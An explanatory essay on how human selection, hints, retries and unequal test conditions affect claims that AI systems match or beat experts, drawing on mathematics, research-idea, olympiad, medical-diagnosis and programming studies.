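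*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an AI system that checks its own proofs. The system, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, has separate components that write, check and revise a proof in turn until the check passes or the system reaches a limit. In December 2025 the researchers ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's check passed 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often one that made it trivial.

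That left thirteen problems. Nine already had solutions in the literature, so Aletheia had found something new on four. The mathematicians who sorted the answers didn't write the four proofs, though they corrected minor inaccuracies in some answers. But without their sorting, a user would have had 212 answers and no way of knowing which four mattered. Feng and colleagues published the whole count because people usually report only the successes.

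Feng and colleagues also ran Aletheia twice on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. The two runs used different underlying models. One run solved four problems and the other solved five, by majority verdict of the experts consulted. The main reported result is six, because a problem counted as solved if either run solved it. Picking one of the two runs at random for each problem would have given an average of 4.5. On one problem, the first run's proof was critically flawed and the second's was correct, and experts had to work out which was which. The score of six is accurate, but unlike the scores of four and five, it depends on an expert choosing between the runs.

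### When "try again" is a hint

A retry can give the system information about the answer. Suppose it guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options, and an engineer who knows the answer says "try again" only when the guess is wrong. The system can then choose among the three remaining options, which raises its overall chance of getting the question right from 25% to 50%. If the engineer always asked for a second answer, the request would not reveal whether the first was right.

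Researchers can measure how much human judgment adds to retries by comparing two arms with the same number of retries, given on a fixed schedule in the first and when a person thinks the system needs one in the second. The script in Rodionov's study, which resumed a stalled agent with a reminder of its goal, belongs in the first arm, while an engineer who knows which approach is likely to work and steers the system back to it belongs in the second.

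OpenAI also entered First Proof, and experts regard five of its solutions as correct. OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided the work. Feng and colleagues, who work for a competitor, call this guidance "undisclosed". Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved over half the problems "with varying levels of autonomy". The phrase is fair, but it groups proofs from a system given only the problem statement with proofs from one given an unknown amount of help.

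### Research ideas chosen by a person

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, made selection a separate experimental condition. They recruited 49 natural language processing researchers, who each wrote one research idea within ten days. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and only about 5% remained after software removed near-duplicates.

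In one AI arm, the agent ranked its own ideas by comparing them in pairs, and the top ones went to the reviewers. In the other, Si chose the ideas personally. Each arm, including the human one, had 49 ideas, and software rewrote all of them in the same style. Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas ranked by the agent | AI ideas chosen by Si |
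|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Even without Si's selection, the agent beat the experts on novelty by 0.80 points, compared with 0.97 when Si chose the ideas. On the overall score, the agent's choices led the human ideas by only 0.17 points and Si's choices led by 0.66, so most of that lead appears only when a person chooses. These estimates are rough because each idea had only two to four reviews, and the study was too small to settle the question of overall quality. But if the researchers had run only the arm in which Si chose the ideas and called it "AI ideas", readers would have concluded that the AI's ideas were better all round.

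Si and the agent often disagreed about which ideas were best, and only 17 of the 49 ideas appear in both AI arms. When Si and colleagues tested the agent on pairs of conference papers, one accepted and one rejected, it identified the accepted paper 71.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Reviewers can also be wrong about which ideas are good. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by people and some by the AI, and reviewers scored the results. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones, and that effectiveness fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for AI ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for human ones. The AI ideas therefore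 started ahead on effectiveness and finished behind, although the final gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Heavy selection may partly explain the fall. Someone who picks the most impressive of many proposals picks partly for quality and partly for whatever makes a proposal look better than it is. If half the variation in the picker's scores is error, the top-scoring idea out of 200 will score about 2.7 standard deviations above average, but on average only half of that lead will reflect quality. The reviewers did not pick the ideas, but they also judged written proposals, so an idea that merely sounded good could impress both the picker and the reviewers. An expert who submits one idea has chosen it from a much smaller pool. The study can't show how much of the fall selection explains, because the ideas also differed in who wrote them.

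### Poems chosen by people or at random

Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink (2021) tested selection more directly, in two experiments summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the opening lines of human poems and had it write several continuations of each. People picked the best continuation for some comparisons, and the researchers took one at random for others. The 830 participants saw an AI poem beside a human one and could earn money by identifying which was which.

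Participants could identify the AI poems chosen at random, but couldn't reliably identify the ones people had picked. The model and its prompts were the same in both conditions, so the claim that people can't tell AI poetry from human poetry was true of GPT-2 only when a person selected the poems. Participants also slightly preferred the human poems, whether or not they knew which ones came from the AI.

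A later model passed a similar test without an editor. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), fifty readers each judged six poems, three by established poets and three chosen at random from thirty that an AI wrote. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human. However, people had first led the AI through a workshop, so the human help came before the poems were written instead of after.

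### Olympiad rules

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, offers fixed problems and rules for comparing AI with people, but AI systems have not always worked under the same conditions as the contestants. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explains that contestants work alone and have 4.5 hours for three problems on each of two days. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together earned 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into a formal language that the systems could process. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

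The translators didn't have to solve the problems, so their work revealed less than a hint about the proof would have. But they had to work out exactly what each problem meant, which contestants do themselves within the time limit.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI described much stricter conditions, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access. These rules removed the extra days but did not specify how many attempts a system could make within each session.

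The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, explained that year why such details matter by imagining a team leader who changes the rules for human contestants. The leader gives them days instead of hours, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets the whole team work together and steers them away from unpromising approaches. The leader then submits only their best solutions, and quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough. Tao said that students who would not win even a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold this way, so it is unsafe to compare results obtained under different conditions.

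Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* applies much the same argument to systems that write several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. It likens this to students who work separately and then meet to choose one answer. The comparison is fair in terms of resources, but a system that grades its own solutions has no team leader, and its grading mistakes affect its score. One could equally describe its parallel attempts as its reasoning process. It is not obvious whether they amount to one contestant or many, and reporting the number of attempts and the amount of computing used is more useful than arguing about it.

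The contest's president said that the organisers couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used. *IMO 2025* (2025), a participant's account of the event, proposes that someone outside the AI companies set and publish the conditions. The systems would still work under different conditions from the students, but readers would know what the differences were.

### Three accounts of who did what

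By late 2026, AI systems were proving results that no mathematician had been able to prove, so there was no longer a human score to compare them with. Readers still want to know how much of the work people did. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, writes that when an AI proves a theorem after hundreds or thousands of prompts, a person may have chosen the problem, designed the prompts, guided the search and selected the final argument.

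Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is. In its provenance statement, Anthropic credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude model, which found it with 14 million tokens of output and "no human input". Its researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper has a label on Hexagon, the repository that hosts it, stating that people understand "some parts" of the text.

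This division between finding the result and writing it up is unusually clear. "No human input" presumably covers the time after the run began, since someone must have started it. The statement doesn't include the prompt or the number of other runs or problems on which the model failed. These omissions don't affect the proof, but they matter for estimating how often such a run succeeds.

Three weeks earlier, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had published faster algorithms for two other standard problems, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. Vassilevska Williams explained that the two of them had simplified and strengthened the proof. The published paper therefore combines the model's work with theirs, and readers would need the model's original output to see what it achieved before the two experts improved the argument. Someone who quotes the paper's final running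 times as the model's result credits the model with some of the experts' work.

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds. The proof led to an open dispute. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that the effort began on September 1, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that others had solved two famous problems.

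Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted their method. He also asked whether private material from OpenAI's Codex had contributed.

OpenAI denies using Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett quotes OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck as saying, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof". Bubeck said OpenAI's model had solved the related problem by entirely different means. Howlett notes, however, that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the approaches look different. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the approach,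 so similarity alone doesn't show that OpenAI got it from Buckmaster and Alpöge.

OpenAI also said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. Live Science later reported that, according to OpenAI, Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

The two sides partly disagree about facts, such as whether anyone at OpenAI pointed the agents toward a method because of what they had heard. The prompts and logs could help settle that, but they would be less useful for tracing an influence through training data, which leaves no message in the log. Both sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about credit, because a rumour that a problem is within reach is also a kind of hint. It can lead a company to spend millions of dollars on that problem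 instead of another, even though it contains no mathematics.

### Levels of autonomy and records of intervention

To make such accounts comparable, Feng and colleagues propose grading a result on two scales. The autonomy scale has three levels: H for mainly human work, C for a collaboration in which both sides contribute something essential, and A for work in which the AI produced the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention". The mathematical significance scale runs from 0, for a student exercise, to 4, for a landmark. Keeping the scales separate prevents an easy result from sounding important because no person helped with it. Feng and colleagues grade their four new Erdős results as A0 or A1, and a paper that calculates certain constants in geometry as A2, meaning autonomous and publishable.

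They also propose a "human-AI interaction card", which lists in order what each side did. The short card for the geometry paper shows that a person asked for the constants in one family of cases, Aletheia found them, and the same happened for two more families. Another card shows that a person generalised Aletheia's solution to an Erdős problem, a model suggested a wider generalisation, and people then extended and proved it. Feng and colleagues grade that paper C. Both cards link to the raw prompts and outputs.

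The grades depend on what counts as "essential", and the people who award them may have a stake in the answer. Having humans choose the problem doesn't count against level A. The geometry paper began when researchers noticed that a model had solved a special case in an internal test, so they asked it to solve the general case. Most of the research problems in that test produced no useful result, and Feng and colleagues admit that an intuition for what the system can do may help people find the successes. An A2 grade therefore doesn't mean that Aletheia can produce such papers on request.

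Other scales define their levels differently. The top level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) includes a person who periodically checks the work, adjusts priorities and refines the plan. Feng and colleagues would probably call much of that work collaboration, so "the highest level of autonomy" is unclear unless the writer names the scale.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community, covers selection more fully. It recommends that AI companies document how they came to use AI on each problem, along with the model, prompts, time and cost. It also recommends that a company releasing many results at once report how many comparable problems its models failed to solve. Readers would then know, for example, that an AI solved four of the 700 problems it was given, which is far more useful for predicting whether it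 will solve the next one than knowing only that it solved four.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, wants authors to disclose it by function, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof. Guo would also subtract from a mathematician's credit everything that standard AI tools could have done, even if the mathematician did it by hand. That may be reasonable for awarding prizes, but it's a poor way to describe a study arm, because the description of the same work would change whenever the tools improved.

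A card also works best when there is little to record, such as three questions and three answers that fit on one page. The work of 10,000 agents is too long for that. For essential AI contributions, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the most important prompts and outputs, so somebody has to select those too. A complete log avoids this selection, but few people will read it.

### Experts also get hints and discard drafts

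Mathematicians also choose problems they expect to solve, ask colleagues for ideas and throw away most of what they write, so one could object that all this holds AI to a standard that no expert meets. Feng and colleagues describe a case in which a team of computer scientists got stuck on a question about numbers and asked number theorists for help. The question reached Carlo Pagano, who answered it and passed it on to colleagues, some of whom found variants of the argument. Aletheia later found a better bound than any of them. It was being compared with a group of specialists, but it also benefited from human work, because people had already reduced a problem about algorithms to a clean question about numbers.

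The objection is right about drafts. An expert who writes five drafts and submits one relies on their own judgement, which they will also bring to the next job. An AI system does the equivalent when it checks its own answers, and there is no reason to lower the score of either for this. An expert who gets ideas from colleagues at work can also reasonably get them in a study, provided the colleagues don't already know the answer.

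When a researcher picks the best of an AI's answers, the human equivalent is to pick the best answer from several experts. If five experts each had an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, a selector who always recognized a correct answer would find one 67% of the time, the same as with five AI answers at those odds. In Si and colleagues' study, only the AI had this advantage, because Si chose from the agent's large pool of ideas while each expert submitted just one. A fourth arm, in which every expert submitted several ideas and Si picked the best, would show whether selection helps people as much as it helps the AI. It might help them less, since experts have probably discarded their weakest ideas already.

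## The expert arm and the conditions experts work under

The same experts would score differently if they could submit several ideas, use a textbook, work for an extra hour or receive a higher fee. "Human expert" is therefore as incomplete a description of a study arm as "usual care" is in a medical trial. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, AI researchers think critically about machine results but give very little critical thought to how they select and score the people in the comparison.

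### Who the experts were and what they had

Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers' questions, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. Collins (2024), who discusses this study in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, thinks the mediocre human answers are often the more striking part of such results. Doctors on a forum can't examine the patient, so these figures are a poor guide to the advice they would give in their own clinics.

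A *human baseline* is the human score that researchers compare a model's score with. For its baseline, *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology skills that matter for biosecurity, recruited people with a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and two years of programming in Python. It checked their résumés, gave them up to five hours per task, and paid them $200 for each task they finished. It barred AI assistance and enforced the ban by reviewing screenshots of the experts' work and comparing their submissions with AI answers.

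The baseline in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) came from 424 people on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. They had qualified as fact checkers, not as specialists in particular subjects. They earned £15 an hour, spent about three minutes on each question and could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The *ABC-Bench* baseline came from trained biologists working without AI help, so beating it is a different result from beating these generalists, who may have had such help.

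A flat fee per task lets experts earn more per hour by working fast, while an hourly rate gives them no reason to hurry, and neither by itself rewards a correct answer.

A well-qualified expert can still be working outside their field. *SciPredict* (2026), in which people and models predict the results of scientific experiments, matched each expert's specialty to the questions. About three quarters of the experts had doctorates. They answered once, received background material and then answered the same questions again, to mirror how the models were tested. The second round gives some idea of what the material adds, but some of any improvement could come from seeing the questions twice.

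Researchers then have to reduce the experts' scores to one number. Suppose five experts score 10, 15, 20, 20 and 85. Their mean is 30, their median is 20 and their best score is 85, so an AI system that scores 40 beats the mean and the median but scores far below the best expert. The best score also tends to rise as more experts are tested, even if the added experts are no better than the rest. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three experts will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty will be 1.87 above it.

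Readers can allow for these choices only if researchers report them. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, had already called for more rigour on the human side. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, then proposed a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and its questions about baselines suit other fields too. Developers who follow it do three things:

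- describe the people tested and how they recruited them;
- give statistics on their performance, and any differences between their test and the AI's;
- explain how they elicited that performance.

A developer with no human baseline explains why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offers another point of comparison. Elicitation is easy to overlook for human experts because people usually speak of it only for models, but a bored or confused expert can underperform just as a badly prompted model can.

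McCaslin and colleagues, citing a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, note that developers repeatedly describe a model as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

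### Performance and competence

The argument for giving people and machines equal conditions comes from psychology. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows, its *competence*, from what it does when tested, its *performance*. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, apparently surprised. They know something about gravity, but their hands are clumsy, so they drop their toys as if they didn't.

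Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speaking English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, or people machine limits, and checking whether the difference between them remains. For example, image-recognition software labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, which looked absurd. But the software could only choose from a set of labels, and none of them meant that a picture merely looked a bit like a crossword. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, people agreed with the software more often than chance would predict.

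Unequal conditions can also make people look better than they are. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues that compared people with language models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man by the doors holds are old", where "are" has to agree with "keys". People outperformed the models on difficult sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the task with no examples. Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompt, to stand in for the people's training. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

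A few examples in a prompt aren't equivalent to a training session, and it's debatable whether they help too much or too little. But training one side and giving the other nothing was clearly a worse match, and correcting it was enough to remove the human lead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this kind of mismatch among the ways comparisons become uneven.

The same reasoning applies to experts. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who fails to solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. Nobody would conclude that the student can't do mathematics. Similarly, a doctor who misses a diagnosis without a reference book may still be able to make it with one.

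### Doctors without their books

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, compared a system built by their employer, Microsoft, with 21 doctors from the US and UK. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises in which the doctor or the system started with a few sentences about a patient, asked questions, ordered tests and gave a final diagnosis. An AI model called the Gatekeeper had the full case and revealed only what a clinician could learn from each request. If the published case didn't include a requested test, the Gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test wouldn't help with the diagnosis.

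The AI system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors, including one who ranks the possible diagnoses, one who challenges them and one who watches the cost. In its most accurate configuration, several of these panels worked on each case independently, and another panel picked the final diagnosis.

The expert arm consisted of 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They started from the same summaries as the AI and questioned the same Gatekeeper through a chat window. The researchers set no time limit but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information.

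| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o with a short prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 with a short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best doctor got 41% right. If all 21 doctors had been equally skilled and had each done 36 cases, luck alone would have put the top score at about 33%, so this doctor was probably more skilled than the group's average, but still scored below GPT-4o. The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI scores cover all 304. This difference doesn't favour the AI, because it tended to do better on the newest cases.

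Nori and colleagues had good reasons for the ban. They wanted to measure what the doctors could do on their own. The cases are online, so a doctor could have found the published answer by searching. Some search engines show AI-written summaries, which would have given the expert arm help from AI.

But the ban also kept doctors from using resources they normally rely on. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that doctors in practice consult textbooks, colleagues and care guidelines, and sometimes language models. A language model has absorbed a great deal of medical writing in training and could still draw on it during the test. The restriction therefore put the doctors at a greater disadvantage, even though both arms had the same instructions and the same Gatekeeper. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reduced the result to a rate "more than four times higher than a group of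 experienced physicians".

*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that *Science* published the study in October 2026, now with doctors "using textbooks and the internet". *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news story, gives the scores as 22% for doctors without references, 36% for doctors with them and 83% for MAI-DxO. On these scores, the system was nearly four times as accurate as doctors without references and 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them.

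If different doctors worked under the two conditions, some of the 14-point gain may reflect their skill, and any doctor who found a published case online would have increased the gain. Even so, it is large compared with the scaffold's effect on the strongest model in the 2025 version. MAI-DxO raised o3's score by at most 7 points, though weaker models gained more. The AI arm had also changed by 2026. According to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, the best results now came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from stronger models.

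Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) cautions that the doctors weren't specialists working together, and 박 reports the same objection from the technology site TechCrunch. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients, so a doctor who gave a wrong answer in the study might have made a sensible referral in a clinic. Nori and colleagues themselves asked whether such systems should be compared with individual doctors or with hospital-like teams. A team seems the more natural comparator for a system designed to imitate one, although one model playing five roles lacks the differences in training that five people would have.

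The choice of cases also affects the comparison. The journal's cases are hard and none of the patients are healthy, so the 2025 study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy patient. On cases from emergency admissions in the 2026 version, the system got 80% right and doctors 47%, a smaller ratio than on the journal's cases.

### How long each side has

The time limit can determine whether an AI system or an expert scores higher, even if their abilities stay the same. Suppose an AI system scores 50 after one hour and 55 after ten, while an expert who spends most of the first hour reading scores 20 after one hour and 70 after ten. The AI system would win a one-hour test but lose a ten-hour one.

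*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the AI research skill of models and of 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Earlier tests, such as RE-Bench (2024) from the evaluation group METR, measured research judgement and programming together. In *TasteVal*, the person or model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same AI programmer carried out the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had a long budget, with up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip and 120 hours of elapsed time.

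The experts had favourable conditions in other respects. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline, whereas each model's result is an average over six attempts per task. Even with a long budget, which gives experts time to catch up with a model that makes faster early progress, the expert baseline needed 2.3 times as much experimental computing as the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

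Equal hours don't mean equal effort, however. A budget of 120 clock hours is five days and nights, and a model doesn't need to sleep. The computing limit covered only the experiments, so a model could reason as much as time allowed. Giving both arms the same amount of money would favour the AI even more, since an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The measure of success matters as much as the budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn hold the score fixed and compare how much computing each side needed to reach it, the best models' standing relative to experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When they hold the budget fixed and compare final scores, it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Quoting only the first figure makes experts appear to be falling behind much faster than the final scores suggest.

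### Three ways to match the arms

Firestone's argument doesn't always lead to identical conditions. Psychologists who study how different species respond to rewards give rodents water and adults money, because paying a rat in dollars would tell them nothing about how it learns. In the same spirit, researchers comparing AI with experts can give both sides the same conditions, each side its best conditions or each side its usual ones. For diagnosis, the choices might look like this:

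| Conditions | Doctors | AI system | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both | A case summary and a fixed budget for tests, with no outside sources | The same | One side diagnoses better under these restrictions |
| Each side's best | A team of specialists with references and ample time | The strongest model and scaffold, with several attempts | One side's strongest performance exceeds the other's |
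| Each side's usual | A generalist who looks things up and refers patients | The product as a clinic would run it | Patients would get more accurate diagnoses from one service than from the other |

As in medical trials, identical conditions suit a study with an explanatory aim, and usual working conditions suit one with a pragmatic aim. In practice, the two sides' conditions are never completely identical. For example, Microsoft's engineers had 248 older cases from the same series as the test cases on which to refine MAI-DxO, so equally prepared experts would need to practise on those older cases too.

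A win is hardest to dismiss when both sides work under their best conditions, because no one can attribute the loss to a missing book or a poor prompt. This is also the most expensive comparison, and researchers can never be sure they have found the best conditions for either side. *TasteVal* comes fairly close to the best conditions for individual experts, but its experts designed experiments without AI help, which many of them would probably use in their own jobs.

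Problems arise when the two arms come from different rows of the table. Microsoft's "four times" claim compared the AI's best configuration with doctors working under restrictions. Replacing that configuration with o3 and a short prompt would hardly have changed the ratio, because o3 alone scored 78.6%. Giving the doctors their references changed it by more than a third in the 2026 version.

Researchers who compare usual conditions need to decide whose conditions they mean. A doctor in a teaching hospital can consult a specialist down the corridor, so neither 22% nor 36% describes the care a patient would get there. Nori and colleagues see a stronger case for the system in remote and under-resourced places. A doctor working alone there with a textbook and an internet connection is much closer to the group that scored 36%.

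## The arm in which people use the AI

Researchers run uplift studies to find out how much a chatbot adds for someone, such as a doctor, who already has a textbook and an internet connection. Paskov and colleagues define such studies as measuring the effect of "access to and/or use of" an AI system, and McCaslin and colleagues cite an earlier definition with the same wording. The phrase combines access and use, interventions that can have quite different effects.

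A law firm that wants its lawyers to review contracts with AI has at least four options. It can permit them to use a chatbot and let them decide whether and how to use it. It can make sure they use it, for instance by requiring the chatbot's comments on every contract. It can teach them to write good prompts and catch the chatbot's mistakes. Or it can buy a product in which an engineer has written the prompts and decided when the lawyer sees the AI's opinion.

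Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a purpose-built system with 70 clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate*, using GPT-4 with a system prompt for working with a doctor on a diagnosis. The doctor and the AI assessed the case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. If doctors did better with this system than with a plain chatbot, the cause could be the prompt, the separate assessments or the synthesis.

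### Analysis by assignment and by actual use

When people are free to ignore the AI, researchers have to decide whom to compare. Suppose a firm picks 100 of its 200 lawyers at random and gives them access to a chatbot. Half of the 100 use it, which raises their score on a test review from 60 to 70. The other half are more experienced, never open it and score 70 without it. The group with access averages 70. The group without access has the same mix of lawyers and averages 65.

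An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares all the lawyers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, whether or not they used it, with all those assigned no access, and shows a gain of 5 points. Comparing users with non-users in the group with access shows no difference, even though the chatbot raised every user's score by 10 points. This comparison misses the gain because the lawyers chose whether to use the chatbot, and the less experienced ones did.

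Researchers can recover the 10 points without comparing users and non-users:

effect of use = effect of assignment ÷ (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the comparator)

Here that is 5 ÷ (0.5 − 0) = 10. The formula assumes that access makes no difference to people who don't use the AI, and that nobody uses it only because they were told not to. The answer applies to people who use the AI if they are allowed to and don't otherwise. It doesn't estimate what would happen if the firm made its experienced lawyers use the chatbot. A firm considering buying licences for everyone should look at the 5 points, while a lawyer who already intends to use the chatbot may care more about the 10.

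METR's trial of programmers shows how much being allowed to use AI can differ from using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one. In the AI arm, developers could use any AI tool or none. They had a subscription to Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and received basic training in it and occasional feedback. In the other arm, they could use search engines but no generative AI.

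Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. This mistaken belief may help explain the result, since a developer who noticed that the AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

The 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI. Becker and colleagues watched a sample of screen recordings to check actual use. Developers prompted no AI model in 16.4% of the recordings where AI was allowed, and they used AI in 3 of the 54 where it was forbidden, at least once apparently by accident. Permission therefore changed behaviour in about 78% of cases. Applying the formula to logarithms of time, as in the original analysis, turns the 19% into roughly 25%. This estimate is rough because most developers had AI autocomplete running whether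 or not they prompted a model, so access probably affected some of the people whom the calculation treats as non-users.

The trial can't show that AI slowed programmers in general. These developers knew their code extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines, which made it harder for the AI to help. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date. The trial also can't settle how much practice matters. The one developer initially known to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor worked about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared, a second developer reported having over 100 hours of experience before the study, and including that person's tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

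### Doctors with GPT-4

Low use can't explain the result of the best-known trial with doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. All 22 doctors whose chat logs survived used GPT-4. Nobody trained the doctors to prompt it, and 14 of the 50 had used such a chatbot at most once before.

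The doctors had an hour for up to six cases. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the whole answer. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 made no difference.

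Goh and colleagues also had GPT-4 do the six cases alone, and its median score was 92%. The researchers had developed its prompt over several rounds, following published advice on prompting, while the doctors had to write their own. That difference may explain some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors using it, though many people concluded that the doctors had held the AI back.

| Whose answer graders scored | Doctors' own prompts | Researchers' prompt |
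|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | Not tested | 92% |
| The doctor's | 76% | Not tested |

Doctors using GPT-4 scored 76% and GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the two conditions differ in both who wrote the prompt and who gave the final answer. If GPT-4 had scored 78% on the doctors' prompts, most of the gap would come from prompting. A score of 90% would mean that the doctors had ignored or misused a lot of good advice. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain the gap and propose training doctors or giving them ready-made prompts, but the trial did not test either remedy.

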